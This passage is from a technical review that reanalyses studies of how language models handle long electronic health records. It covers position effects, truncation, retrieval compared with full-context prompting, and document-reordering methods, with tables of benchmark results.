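The 95 per cent intervals run from 46.3 to 71.0 for the best band and from 23.2 to 52.5 for the worst. Dividing each width by 3.92 gives standard errors of 6.3 and 7.5 points, or about 6.9 on average. Since the gap between the best and worst bands grows with noise, ten equally accurate bands with that standard error would have an expected gap of

3.08 × 6.9 = 21.2 points

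The reported gap is 21.9. It would have to reach about 31 points before chance produced one as large only one time in twenty.

Basu gives an interval of 17.7 to 45.2 points for the gap. This doesn't prove an effect, because a best-to-worst gap can't be negative, so its interval will almost always exclude zero. The method also pushes the interval upwards, because Basu repeatedly drew a new random sample from the original questions and recalculated the gap, which adds a second round of noise to the first. With no position effect, the recalculated gaps would average about 21.2 × √2, or 30 points, close to the reported interval's midpoint of 31.5.

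Comparing the middle with the rest avoids this bias, because Basu did not choose the bands by their scores. If every band has a similar standard error, the standard error of the 2.0-point difference is about 4.5 points. The data are therefore consistent with the middle scoring anywhere from 7 points better to 11 points worse than the rest, so the study does not rule out a moderate loss.

The most unusual result is the score in the 20 to 30 per cent band, which is about 15 points above the overall average. With ten bands, a peak that high would occur by chance about one time in 13. If the peak is real, neither primacy nor recency explains it.

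All six variants had a similar curve, which Basu treats as support for the effect. But they answered the same questions, so a band that happened to contain hard questions would lower all six scores. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by moving the same gold document to different positions. In Basu's study, each question belongs to a single band, and the eight inner bands have only about 23 questions each. The breakdown by specialty has even less data. Cardiology had the deepest mid-timeline dip, but that curve rests on 24 rows per model spread over five bands.

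### Most of the record never reached the models

The records averaged about 78,000 tokens, far more than most of the variants could take. Fleming and colleagues reserved 256 tokens for the answer and some room for the instruction, then kept as much of the most recent part of each record as would fit. Only 19.6 per cent of the records fitted in full in GPT-4's window of about 32,000 tokens, and none fitted in a window of 2,048 tokens.

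Basu appears to have scored the answers released with MedAlign. The table shows roughly how much of an average record each variant received, and the share of its answers that clinicians marked correct.

| Variant | Window | Part of a 78,000-token record received | Marked correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, in chunks | 32,768 | All, in three chunks | 65.0% |
| GPT-4 | 32,768 | Latest 42% | 60.1% |
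| GPT-4, restricted | 2,048 | Latest 2% | 51.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 2,048 | Latest 2% | 35.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 2,048 | Latest 2% | 33.3% |
| MPT-7B-Instruct | 2,048 | Latest 2% | 31.7% |

In a record of this length, with text spread evenly along the timeline, five of the six variants never received the band where accuracy peaked, so a good position in the prompt can't explain their accuracy on it. Four of the six also never received the band where accuracy was lowest.

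A middle effect is possible in the standard GPT-4 variant, because the worst band would have appeared about 28 to 52 per cent of the way through its prompt. The chunked variant started with the oldest 30,000 tokens and revised its answer after each new chunk. There, the worst band would have fallen at the end of the second chunk and the start of the third, close to the edges of both prompts.

GPT-4 still answered correctly more than half the time when restricted to about 2 per cent of an average record. Some questions may need little information from the record. For others, the model's input may have included the answer in text copied into a later note, rather than the mention Basu located. Basu does not explain how to assign a position when an answer matches several entries.

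Basu discusses truncation as a limitation of a later experiment but not of this one. For at least four of the six variants, the curve mostly compares questions whose located evidence had been truncated. A better test would use records that fit in the context window and ask the same questions with the notes in opposite orders, which would change a fact's place in the prompt but not its age.

### The evidence was found and the answers were wrong

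In the later experiment, Basu compared ways of choosing text for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using 83 questions about 74 patients. The full-record condition kept only the first 16,384 tokens, so it dropped the latest events in long records, whereas Fleming and colleagues dropped the earliest. The search methods and a small selection program that Basu trained each supplied 20 sentences plus the five most recent events. In another method, the record was summarised in chunks and the model answered from the summaries. Claude Haiku judged the answers against the reference evidence.

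| Text supplied | Evidence in the middle (30 questions) | Evidence elsewhere (53 questions) | All 83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record, cut to fit | 6.7% | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| Keyword search | 3.3% | 1.9% | 2.4% |
| Search by meaning | 0.0% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Summaries of chunks | 20.0% | 11.3% | 14.5% |
| Basu's selection program | 16.7% | 30.2% | 25.3% |

The full-record condition shows no sign of a lost-in-the-middle effect, with 2 correct answers out of 30 in the middle and 1 out of 53 elsewhere. Basu designed the selection program to counter this effect, but it did worse in the middle than elsewhere. Summaries of chunks gave one more correct answer in the middle than the selection program did.

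Basu reported that keyword search found the evidence for 98.8 per cent of the 83 questions but led to only two correct answers. The measure of success was very loose, because a search counted as successful if any sentence it returned shared one word of at least four letters with the reference answer. A word like "patient" could be enough. Basu also used a language model to check whether a returned sentence implied the reference evidence or followed from it. By that standard, keyword search succeeded on 38 questions, and Qwen answered none of them correctly.

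Even when Basu supplied only the sentence labelled as evidence and the five latest events, Qwen got 9 of 83 questions right. Perhaps the model was too weak for the questions, or many of the labelled sentences did not contain enough to answer them. Distractors probably caused some of the errors too. Qwen answered ten questions correctly when keyword search returned one sentence, and two when it returned twenty. Basu classified 64.2 per cent of the failures with twenty sentences as plausible answers based on the wrong item in the record.

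The selection program had the opposite result. On 52 questions, none of the sentences it selected shared a qualifying word with the reference, but Qwen still answered 13 of them correctly. Basu concludes that text suited to the question matters more than text containing the evidence.

One of Basu's own checks suggests a less flattering explanation. Claude Haiku judged the responses again without the reference evidence, deciding only whether each was a specific answer or whether it hedged, refused or missed the question. Of the 83 responses produced with the selection program, 21 had been judged correct and 14 were now judged specific, and the two judgements agreed on 54. These totals imply that 18 of the 21 "correct" responses were judged not specific.

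Basu suggests that the second judgement penalised harmless phrases such as "based on the record". Alternatively, the program may often have supplied irrelevant text, so that Qwen replied that it had found nothing, and the reference happened to be negative too. The program found a matching sentence for only 34.9 per cent of the questions, but when Basu retrained it in 27 configurations, including the original one, the rate was 94 to 100 per cent. Basu attributes the difference to the evaluation set-up. Until someone explains the difference more fully, the experiment is a poor guide to how a hospital should select text.

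### Tests that change length or position

Other comparisons on clinical text vary how much text a model receives or where a fact appears in it. Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, grouped patients by the length of their records. Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *CliCARE*, gave a model up to 2,000, 8,000 or 20,000 tokens. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, inserted invented facts at different places in French biomedical text. The table lists what changed in each comparison, and includes a comparison of two of the GPT-4 variants in MedAlign.

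| Comparison | Place of the fact in the prompt | Amount of text | Patients and questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basu: ten bands of the timeline | Not controlled | Differs between models | Different in each band |
| Saukkoriipi and colleagues: four record lengths | Not measured | Varied | Different in each group |
| Li and colleagues: three token limits | Not measured | Varied | The same |
| Fleming and colleagues: two windows for GPT-4 | Not measured | Varied | The same |
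| Touchent and de la Clergerie: three positions, five lengths | Varied | Varied | Invented facts of the same kinds |

### Longer records belong to different patients

Saukkoriipi and colleagues tested 14 open models on 1,664 questions about 183 patients who had been screened or treated for breast cancer. The models received each full record, followed by the question, and chose from a list of permitted answers or gave a number. The records ranged from 1,420 to 26,739 tokens. The table gives the percentage accuracy of six of the models.

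| Model | 1,420–5,808 tokens | 5,808–8,197 | 8,197–11,635 | 11,635–26,739 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 96.4 | 94.9 | 95.8 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 96.3 | 95.2 | 94.4 | 94.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 94.6 | 93.4 | 93.5 | 89.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.3 | 56.1 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 67.9 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 76.2 |
| Poro-2-70B | 92.6 | 89.1 | 72.4 | 6.2 |

The two best models scored 2.6 and 1.6 points lower in the longest group than in the shortest. With about 416 questions in each group, chance could explain either drop. Gemma-3-27B's 5.3-point drop is harder to attribute to chance, although answers about the same patient are not independent and each group has only about 46 patients.

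Poro-2-70B, a model adapted for Finnish, has a context limit of 8,192 tokens, and its performance collapsed on longer records because their text did not fit. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's performance declined on records well within its context window. That model writes out its reasoning before answering, and the researchers capped its output at 1,000 tokens, so it may sometimes have reached the cap before giving an answer.

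Gemma-3-4B improved by 8.3 points as records grew, and a medical version of it improved by 7.3. Extra length is unlikely to have helped such small models. The researchers warn that the length groups contain different patients and a different mix of questions, because they asked about tumours and treatment only where those questions applied. Some questions were also much harder than others. Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.7 per cent when asked whether a patient had received drug treatment before surgery, but 97.6 per cent on two other questions, so a modest change in the mix could hide a real effect of length or create a false one.

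The study did not measure where each answer appeared. The prompt listed 26 fields, several for pathology, in a fixed order, so an answer's position depended on the type of document it was in as well as the document's date. In the invented examples published with the study, the same lymph node result appears in three fields, so missing it in one might not matter.

Finnish text also fills the context window quickly. The longest record had 5,508 words and averaged about 4.9 tokens per word, four times the rate that Balde and colleagues measured for English medical abstracts with Llama 3.1's tokenizer. The difference is smaller for the same content, because Finnish often uses one word where English needs several. Still, a window that holds a patient's notes in English may be too small for equivalent notes in Finnish.

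### More text about the same patients

Giving one model different amounts of the same record keeps differences between patients from affecting the comparison. In MedAlign, GPT-4 answered 60.1 per cent of the instructions correctly with the 32,000-token window and 51.8 per cent with the 2,048-token limit, a difference of about 25 answers out of 303. The longer prompts produced better results because they contained more of the evidence. This benefit outweighed any harm from the added length, but the comparison cannot measure the two effects separately.

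Covering the whole record in chunks raised the figure again, to 65.0 per cent, but clinicians ranked the resulting answers lower on average than those from a single 32,000-token prompt. Chunking may have avoided some errors while making the answers less useful, though the difference in rank was very small.

Li and colleagues built CliCARE to condense a cancer patient's record, match it to treatment guidelines, and write a summary and recommendation. They tested it with Qwen3-8B at limits of 2,000, 8,000 and 20,000 tokens. On records from a Chinese cancer hospital, the 20,000-token version beat the 2,000-token version in 50 per cent of comparisons. Against the 8,000-token version, it won 36 per cent and lost 30 per cent, and the rest were ties. On American records, it won 44 per cent of comparisons with the 8,000-token version and lost 34 per cent.

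If each comparison used the study's 200 test patients, the advantage of the 20,000-token limit over the 8,000-token limit is 12 patients in China and 20 in the United States, and chance could explain both. Many records were also too short to benefit from the higher limit. The longest third averaged 9,411 tokens in the Chinese data and 6,463 in the American data. Raising the limit from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens restored much of a typical record, but raising it to 20,000 added text for only some patients. The experiment therefore mostly measures how much truncation hurts performance.

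The researchers also scored the full CliCARE system separately for short, medium and long records. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores for summaries of the Chinese records were almost identical, at 4.98, 4.96 and 4.99 out of 5. With Qwen3-8B, they were 3.23, 3.27 and 2.98. The three groups contain different patients. CliCARE also condenses older notes before the model writes the summary, so a record twice as long does not produce a prompt twice as long. Gemini's scores are so close to the maximum that a small loss would be hard to detect.

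### Moving a fact through French text

Of these tests, only Touchent and de la Clergerie's deliberately varied the position of the evidence. They inserted an invented sentence, such as one giving a patient's morphine dose, at the start, middle or end of a French biomedical text of 512 to 8,192 tokens. The model had to determine whether the text contained a given fact. In half the cases the text contained a similar sentence with different details, such as another drug or dose, so recognising the topic was not enough.

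The study compared two ways of training an encoder. One encoder learned only by filling in missing words, while the other spent part of its training predicting the next word. The second was right on 62.2 per cent of the test cases and the first on 51.6 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The difference was largest for facts in the middle of the text. The first encoder's accuracy fell from 57 per cent at 512 tokens to 43 per cent at 8,192.

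These percentages correspond to 140 and 116 correct answers out of 225. The first encoder was therefore no better than guessing overall, and its apparent decline with length is based on about 45 cases at each length. With so few cases, a score of 43 per cent is also consistent with guessing. The results are good evidence that the second training method helped, but weak evidence about how accuracy varies with position, if at all.

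The task is also harder in one respect than question answering with a chat model. The researchers kept each encoder fixed and trained a small classifier on the single list of numbers it produced for the whole text. The encoder had to preserve the morphine dose in that list with no indication of which fact the question would concern. A chat model can still use the original sentence after it receives the question, so it might do far better on the same texts. Repeating the test with a chat model would also require more cases, because reliably detecting a 10-point difference between two positions at this level of accuracy takes about 380 cases at each, and the French test had about 75.

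## Whole record, latest notes or retrieved passages

Software can fit a patient's record into a prompt by including the whole record, keeping only the latest notes, or using retrieval.

Suppose a patient had a severe rash after taking amoxicillin 12 years ago, and a doctor asks a model which antibiotics are safe. If the prompt contains the whole record, the model has to find one line about the reaction among thousands. If it contains only the latest notes, the reaction appears only if someone has mentioned it recently. Retrieval can return a note of any age, but a search for safe antibiotics may return twenty recent prescriptions and leave out the note about the rash. It may also return the line about the rash without the line that names the drug.

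Some records are too long to include whole. Myers, Dligach and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation vs. Long-Context Input for Clinical Reasoning over EHRs*, cite earlier research in which nearly one in five emergency patients arrived with a chart of more than 200,000 words. By OpenAI's rule of thumb, 200,000 words is about 267,000 tokens, or roughly a quarter of a one-million-token context window. In their own data, the notes from a single hospital stay averaged 74,000 to 108,000 tokens, depending on the task, and the notes from the longest stay totaled 1.4 million.

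### 508 questions about 68 patients

Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, compared these approaches on real records from Stanford. Their benchmark, BRIE, simulates a doctor looking up a patient's history when admitting them to hospital. The 68 patients had a median of 400 earlier notes, and one had 9,319. The researchers included only adults with at least 100 notes, so these histories are longer than most.

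Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted dated facts from the earlier notes, removed duplicates, and wrote questions and answers. It also received the admission note, which helped it choose relevant questions, but the answers could draw only on the earlier notes. Two physicians reviewed each question. Of 675 fully reviewed questions, the researchers kept 508 that were clinically relevant and had an answer that at least one reviewer found complete, relevant and free of made-up information. Both reviewers accepted the answer for only 308, but in a sample of their disagreements, most were about the level of detail.

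The typical answer contains five facts. For each one, the researchers found its most recent mention, since clinicians often copy old findings into new notes. For half of the questions, all the facts needed were within about the last 38,000 tokens, which helps explain why using only the latest notes can work well. For 63 questions, at least one fact was more than 180,000 tokens back, and the furthest was 7.2 million tokens back.

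The researchers tested nine models with up to five strategies each. Two strategies supplied the latest notes, up to either the model's full context window or 180,000 tokens. Two others retrieved 50 passages, about 50,000 tokens, by matching keywords or comparing meaning. In the fifth, which only the two Claude models used, an agent planned its own searches and read notes over several steps.

The main score, fact recall, is the share of facts in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer. The table shows six of the models.

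| Model | Latest notes, full window | Latest 180,000 tokens | Keyword search | Search by meaning | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.790 | 0.771 | 0.698 | 0.797 | 0.712 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.748 | 0.754 | 0.682 | 0.758 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.734 | 0.696 | 0.644 | 0.725 | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.720 | 0.722 | 0.671 | 0.753 | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.683 | 0.686 | 0.652 | 0.749 | 0.641 |
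| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.425 | 0.432 | 0.500 | 0.617 | not tested |

Cahoon and colleagues report a best recall of 0.78, slightly below the top two figures in their detailed results. By any of these figures, the best system left out more than a fifth of the facts. Invented facts were much rarer than omissions. In answers to a sample of 50 questions, 99.2 per cent of the facts had support somewhere in the record. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (2026) argues on similar grounds that the main limit on clinical tools will be failure to find the right part of a record.

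The check for invented content accepted any statement that a single note supported, so a dose that was correct in 2019 but has since changed could pass.

Some of the omissions may also be differences of interpretation. For 87 of 100 sampled questions, physicians approved at least one other reasonable reading, with its own reference answer. Scoring each response against the reference that gave it the highest recall raised average recall by 0.12. Taking the best of several scores raises the result even by chance, so the correction for differences of interpretation should probably be smaller.

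### What retrieval saves

For eight of the nine models, retrieving passages by meaning gave higher recall than filling the window with the latest notes, though the gain was less than 0.02 for four of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 gained the most, and they were among the weakest models when given the latest notes. Strong models can apparently cope with most of the irrelevant text, so the main benefit of retrieval for them is lower cost.

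Cahoon and colleagues report that search by meaning used 329,697 fewer tokens per question, a 69 per cent reduction, and estimate that it would cut the cost of running the whole benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 by $837, or 86 per cent. The token and dollar savings match exactly at Opus's price of $5 per million input tokens, and they imply that the latest-notes prompts averaged about 380,000 tokens. Retrieving 50,000 tokens instead would therefore save about 87 per cent. The 69 per cent may be an average of the reductions for individual patients, which would give short records as much weight as long ones.

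The next table shows recall and the estimated cost per question. The cost in the first row is for a record that fills the million-token window. With an average benchmark record, the same question would cost about $1.90.

| Model and strategy | Fact recall | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, latest notes, full window | 0.790 | $5.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, latest 180,000 tokens | 0.771 | $0.90 |
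| Claude Opus 4.7, search by meaning | 0.797 | $0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, agent | 0.712 | $0.13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, search by meaning | 0.749 | $0.05 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, search by meaning | 0.758 | $0.01 |

A hospital that accepted recall 0.03 lower could therefore use a small open model with retrieval for less than a hundredth of the cost of giving Opus an average record. These estimates leave out the cost of preparing the notes for search and any discount for sending the same notes again.

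### Evidence cut off and evidence overlooked

Questions with evidence more than 180,000 tokens back partly test the effect of truncation. Recall on these questions was 0.25 lower than on the rest with the 180,000-token cap, and 0.16 lower with the latest notes filling the window. Recall did not drop significantly with search by meaning, so these questions were probably not much harder in themselves.

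Truncation explains at least part of the loss, since raising the cap reduced it. It probably explains some of the remaining 0.16 too. Six of the nine models had working limits of 262,000 tokens or less, so a fact 300,000 tokens back was missing from their prompts under either latest-notes strategy. When asked how doctors had managed a patient's first episode of atrial fibrillation, GPT-5.4 could not find the relevant note because the note was outside the window.

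In other cases, the model missed evidence that was in the prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 overlooked a 2019 lung function test that showed severe airflow obstruction in a patient who now had a cough and breathlessness. For another patient, it contradicted itself about whether a bone marrow biopsy existed. For a third, it confused separate admissions and left out the bacterium causing a urinary infection and the antibiotics that would work against it. The same model got all three right with search by meaning.

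Cahoon and colleagues attribute these errors to duplicated text and unclear dates, which is plausible but rests on their reading of individual cases. Prompt length or the position of the evidence could also have contributed, since retrieval changes both while removing duplicates. Removing only the duplicates, or keeping every note and changing the order, would help separate these causes.

Recall was lower under every strategy for questions that required evidence from several encounters. The drop was 0.10 with the capped latest notes, 0.12 with a full window, 0.13 with search by meaning, 0.14 with keyword search and 0.20 with the agent. When asked about one patient's history of pancreatitis, Gemini 2.5 Pro, working from the latest notes, reported alcohol-related attacks in December 2020 and May 2022. It left out admissions in June and August 2022, when the patient's lipase, an enzyme that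 usually rises in pancreatitis, was normal. A doctor who read only that answer might be too quick to diagnose another attack.

Retrieval doesn't solve this problem, perhaps because it ranks passages by how well each matches the question. Fifty passages about the two best-documented attacks could crowd out the only mention of a third.

### Scans, antibiotics and diagnoses

How well the latest notes work depends on how the evidence is spread through the record. Myers and colleagues tested this with three tasks, each using 200 hospital stays of at least a week. The models had to list the scans a patient had received, reconstruct the antibiotic treatment for a serious infection, or name the main diagnoses. The researchers compared up to 128,000 tokens of the latest notes with 60 passages retrieved by meaning, which had 128 tokens each, or 7,680 in total.

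The table gives F1 scores as percentages. A scan counts as correct if its type is right and its date is off by no more than a day, and an antibiotic counts as correct if its name is right.

| Task | Model | 60 retrieved passages | Latest 8,000 tokens | Latest 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | GPT-4o-mini | 64.0 | 18.5 | 66.4 |
| Scans | o4-mini | 73.5 | 22.2 | 77.0 |
| Scans | DeepSeek-R1 | 75.3 | 23.3 | 77.1 |
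| Antibiotics | GPT-4o-mini | 77.7 | 66.3 | 75.6 |
| Antibiotics | o4-mini | 80.1 | 67.1 | 77.5 |
| Antibiotics | DeepSeek-R1 | 77.9 | 62.7 | 73.2 |
| Diagnoses | GPT-4o-mini | 38.1 | 38.6 | 39.2 |
| Diagnoses | o4-mini | 39.8 | 41.4 | 41.3 |
| Diagnoses | DeepSeek-R1 | 39.8 | 41.8 | 38.5 |

Scans take place throughout a stay, so the latest notes miss most of them. Given the latest 8,000 tokens of notes, which covered 11 per cent of an average stay, the models found 11 to 14 per cent of the scans. With retrieval, they found far more from about the same amount of text. All three models still did best with the longest prompts, though by less than 4 points.

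For diagnoses, the amount and choice of text hardly mattered. Doctors tend to repeat the main diagnoses in their daily notes, so the last few probably contain most of them. The reference lists were also uncertain, because another model had filtered billing codes to decide which diagnoses were important. The researchers suspect that this kind of problem limited every score.

Antibiotic dates provide the strongest evidence here for using a long prompt. Myers and colleagues measured how much each predicted course of treatment overlapped with the one an infection specialist had recorded, where 1 is a perfect match. o4-mini scored 0.586 with 60 retrieved passages and 0.660 with the latest 64,000 tokens. One passage can name a drug, but working out its dates may require both the note recording when it was started and the note recording when it was stopped.

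Doubling the limit to 128,000 tokens lowered o4-mini's score to 0.611 and GPT-4o-mini's from 0.539 to 0.507. The longer prompts contained everything in the shorter ones, so truncation cannot explain the drops. The added length could be the cause, although DeepSeek-R1's score rose slightly. Changes this small might also be due to chance.

### Full histories against selected notes

*Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2025) compared giving models a patient's full history with giving them only the notes known to contain the answer. A hospital would not have this perfect selection, but the comparison shows how much the other notes interfere. The study used four sets of questions about American hospital records and four open models with 7 or 32 billion parameters.

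One set has 962 questions that draw on several discharge summaries. Another model graded the free-text answers for correctness, and the scores are given here on a scale of 0 to 100. Qwen2.5-32B scored 67.9 with the full history and 76.0 with only the relevant notes. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, rose from 75.5 to 82.0, and the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 rose from 70.5 to 74.4. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model of the same size, fell from 72.6 to 70.7. The full histories averaged only 9,000 tokens, so irrelevant notes can interfere long before a window is full. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-32B did about as well with the full history (91.0 per cent) as with only the relevant notes (90.3 per cent).

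The researchers then replaced perfect selection with a search by both keywords and meaning, and put the results in date order. They tried six settings, which differed in how many passages the search found and whether the prompt included the whole note containing each one. They conclude that retrieval beats the full history, but they compare the best of six retrieval scores with a single full-history score. The table also shows the mean of the six retrieval scores for histories of more than 8,000 tokens.

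| Questions | Model | Full history | Best of six retrieval settings | Mean of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several summaries | HuatuoGPT-o1 7B | 70.7 | 70.9 | 65.6 |
| Several summaries | Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9 | 72.7 | 64.6 |
| Several summaries | Qwen2.5-32B | 62.5 | 73.5 | 68.2 |
| One note | HuatuoGPT-o1 7B | 50.3 | 62.0 | 55.4 |
| One note | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.3 | 59.3 | 54.5 |
| One note | Qwen2.5-32B | 50.3 | 60.5 | 55.6 |

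By this fairer comparison, retrieval never did worse than the full history when the answer was in one note. When the question covered several summaries, the full history did better for both 7-billion-parameter models. A hospital that tunes its search on its own records might get closer to the best score, while one that picks a setting without testing should expect a score closer to the mean.

The full history may work better than retrieval for questions about change over time. It did better on 22 of 41 such questions and retrieval did better on 15, but chance could easily explain that difference. Retrieval had a clearer advantage in a group of 47 questions on topics such as discharge instructions and mental state. It did better on 29 of them, and the full history did better on 13.

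### When the whole history fits

*Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) used MedLoCoMo, a benchmark that turns real hospital records into invented conversations between doctors and patients. Its 100 patient histories average 29.5 admissions and about 35,000 tokens. The researchers put 1,000 questions to four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The histories contained answers to 714 of the questions.

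They compared the full history with four strategies limited to 7,000 tokens. These supplied the latest conversations, retrieved passages, short facts that a model had extracted in advance, or a mixture of passages and facts. The table gives the percentage of answerable questions that each model got right.

| Model | Window | Full history | Latest | Passages | Facts | Passages and facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
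| Qwen3-8B | 32,000 | 56.9 | 40.8 | 64.3 | 53.8 | 65.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 7.0 | 56.9 | 67.4 | 57.6 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 128,000 | 52.1 | 35.2 | 51.5 | 41.6 | 54.1 |
| GLM-4-9B | 128,000 | 63.3 | 44.5 | 64.3 | 47.8 | 65.4 |

Averaged over the four models, the full history scored 44.8 per cent and the mixture 63.1 per cent. That comparison is biased against full-context prompting. Mistral-7B produced a valid answer to only 179 of the 1,000 questions when given the full history, and the researchers counted the rest as wrong. More than half of the histories were longer than Qwen3-8B's context window, so some of its results are based on truncated histories.

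The longest history had about 74,000 tokens, so every history fitted in the windows of Llama 3.2-3B and GLM-4-9B. For these two models, the mixture beat the full history by only about 2 points. For both, it was about 6 points better on questions about a single admission, but about half a point worse on questions that compared admissions or traced a change across them. Although these models are small, using the full history did not lower their overall scores on the questions it should suit best.

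Every model did worse with extracted facts alone than with passages. The extraction step kept at most ten facts from each conversation, so it could discard the answer before anyone asked the question.

Qwen3-8B did badly with the latest conversations when the evidence was old. Its accuracy fell from 83.8 per cent when the evidence was within the last few admissions to 36.1 per cent when it was at least 21 admissions back. This decline is mostly due to truncation, because 7,000 tokens hold only about six admissions of average length.

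The other 286 questions contained an assumption that the history did not support. A clinician might make the same mistake by asking why a colleague stopped a patient's warfarin in March when nobody had stopped it. GLM-4-9B rejected the false assumption in 12.2 per cent of cases with the full history and 30.8 per cent with the mixture. Llama 3.2-3B went from 12.9 to 25.9 per cent. MedLoCoMo bases these questions on admissions that nearly fit, and a full history always includes the misleading admission. Even the better rates would be far too low for clinical use.

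### How much depends on the search

In BRIE, Claude Opus 4.7's recall was 0.10 higher with search by meaning than with keyword search. The gain from search by meaning over the latest notes was much smaller. For eight of the nine models, keyword search did worse than filling the context window with the latest notes, so a hospital that tested only keyword search could reasonably conclude that retrieval does not work.

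With a strong model, retrieval can also do worse than truncation. *EHR-RAG* (Cao, Chen and Guo, 2026) used GPT-5 to make predictions from structured records, which list coded diagnoses, prescriptions and test results. It compared the latest events, plain retrieval by meaning, and its own search method. The scores are F1 percentages averaged over the possible outcomes, so a rare outcome counts as much as a common one.

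| Prediction | Latest events | Plain retrieval | EHR-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long hospital stay | 66.5 | 64.8 | 70.2 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 44.4 | 43.4 | 60.9 |
| Heart attack | 58.0 | 59.8 | 76.3 |
| Severity of anaemia | 28.4 | 20.4 | 44.1 |

Plain retrieval did worse than giving the model the latest events on three of the four tasks. A prediction has no single answer for the search to match, and searches by meaning are poor at telling one number from another. A search for anaemia might return an old note that discusses it and leave out yesterday's haemoglobin result.

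Cao and colleagues designed their method to avoid this. It keeps the recent values of each relevant test together as a series, searches for evidence both for and against each outcome, and repeats the search when the model flags missing information. When it ranks text, it favours events near the start and end of the record, on the theory that onset and current condition matter most. That could help with these predictions but would be a poor choice for a question about an operation halfway through the patient's history.

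Agents may avoid some of the limits of a single search. On one task in *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), all three models scored 0.10 to 0.18 higher as agents that searched the chart themselves than as agents that received the full chart at the start. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), on the 90 hardest questions, an agent scored 9.4 points higher than a model given the full record, and repeated retrieval scored about the same as the full record.

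The agent in BRIE did worse than a model given the latest notes, perhaps because it could search only by keyword. It usually stopped after a few steps, but continuing for longer does not guarantee success. In *Synthetic Hospital*, failed sessions averaged 145,000 input tokens, compared with 60,000 for successful ones.

### The best case for each

Including the whole record makes most sense when the model is strong, the record fits comfortably in its context window, and the question depends on many entries. A doctor who asks for every change in a patient's treatment cannot know in advance which words to search for. A search also cannot establish that something never happened, because a mention of it may be in a passage the search did not return. Retrieval's accuracy advantage was small for the strongest models in BRIE, and current models may need it even less.

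Retrieval makes most sense for finding a specific fact in a very long record, especially when the model is small or there are thousands of patients. It is also the only one of the three approaches that can reach an old note in a record too long for the context window.

The latest notes are enough when clinicians keep repeating the relevant information, as they do with a patient's main diagnoses, but these notes are a poor choice for finding an old allergy or a past operation.

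## Ways to reduce and test for position loss

After choosing between whole records and retrieved passages, a clinical team can try to reduce position loss by reordering the documents, having the model read them in separate calls, or training the model further. Turning on thinking mode and repeating the question are easier to try, but their benefits vary by task.

### Putting the best documents in the best places

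The obvious remedy for position loss is to put the most relevant documents in the positions the model uses best. In *Attention Basin*, Yi, Ling and colleagues (2026) found a U-shaped pattern of attention, as Hsieh and colleagues had, and called it the attention basin. The pattern disappeared when they removed punctuation, capital letters and labels such as "Document [1]", so it seems to depend on the model recognising where each document begins and ends. Removing the labels is impractical because clinicians need them to trace claims to their sources.

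Their method, AttnRank, has two steps. The user first runs about 400 prompts with placeholder documents and records how much attention the question gives to each position in the model's first attention layer. For each real question, software then puts the most relevant document in the position with the most attention, the next most relevant in the position with the second most, and so on. The first step happens once per model, and the second takes very little computation. But the first step requires access to the model's attention weights, which commercial services generally do not provide.

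The 2025 draft of *Attention Basin* gives results for ten open models on two sets of questions that each require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Each prompt contained five retrieved documents. The table shows percentage accuracy with the documents in random order, with the most relevant one last, and with AttnRank.

| Model | HotpotQA, random | Relevant last | AttnRank | 2WikiMultiHopQA, random | Relevant last | AttnRank |
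|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | 41.4 | 40.9 | 41.6 | 39.1 | 38.4 | 39.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.5 | 38.9 | 42.2 | 29.6 | 33.1 | 32.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 38.4 | 40.7 | 41.0 | 30.2 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.4 | 43.2 | 43.1 | 32.2 | 33.4 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 44.8 | 44.8 | 46.3 | 37.4 | 39.4 | 38.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 39.5 | 39.8 | 41.8 | 27.1 | 28.0 | 28.2 |
| DeepSeek-LLM 7B | 42.1 | 41.5 | 45.1 | 27.8 | 30.5 | 31.3 |
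| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 | 30.1 | 33.3 | 34.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 32.7 | 33.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.3 | 54.6 | 54.6 | 41.2 | 43.4 | 43.6 |
| Mean | 42.6 | 43.6 | 44.7 | 32.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |

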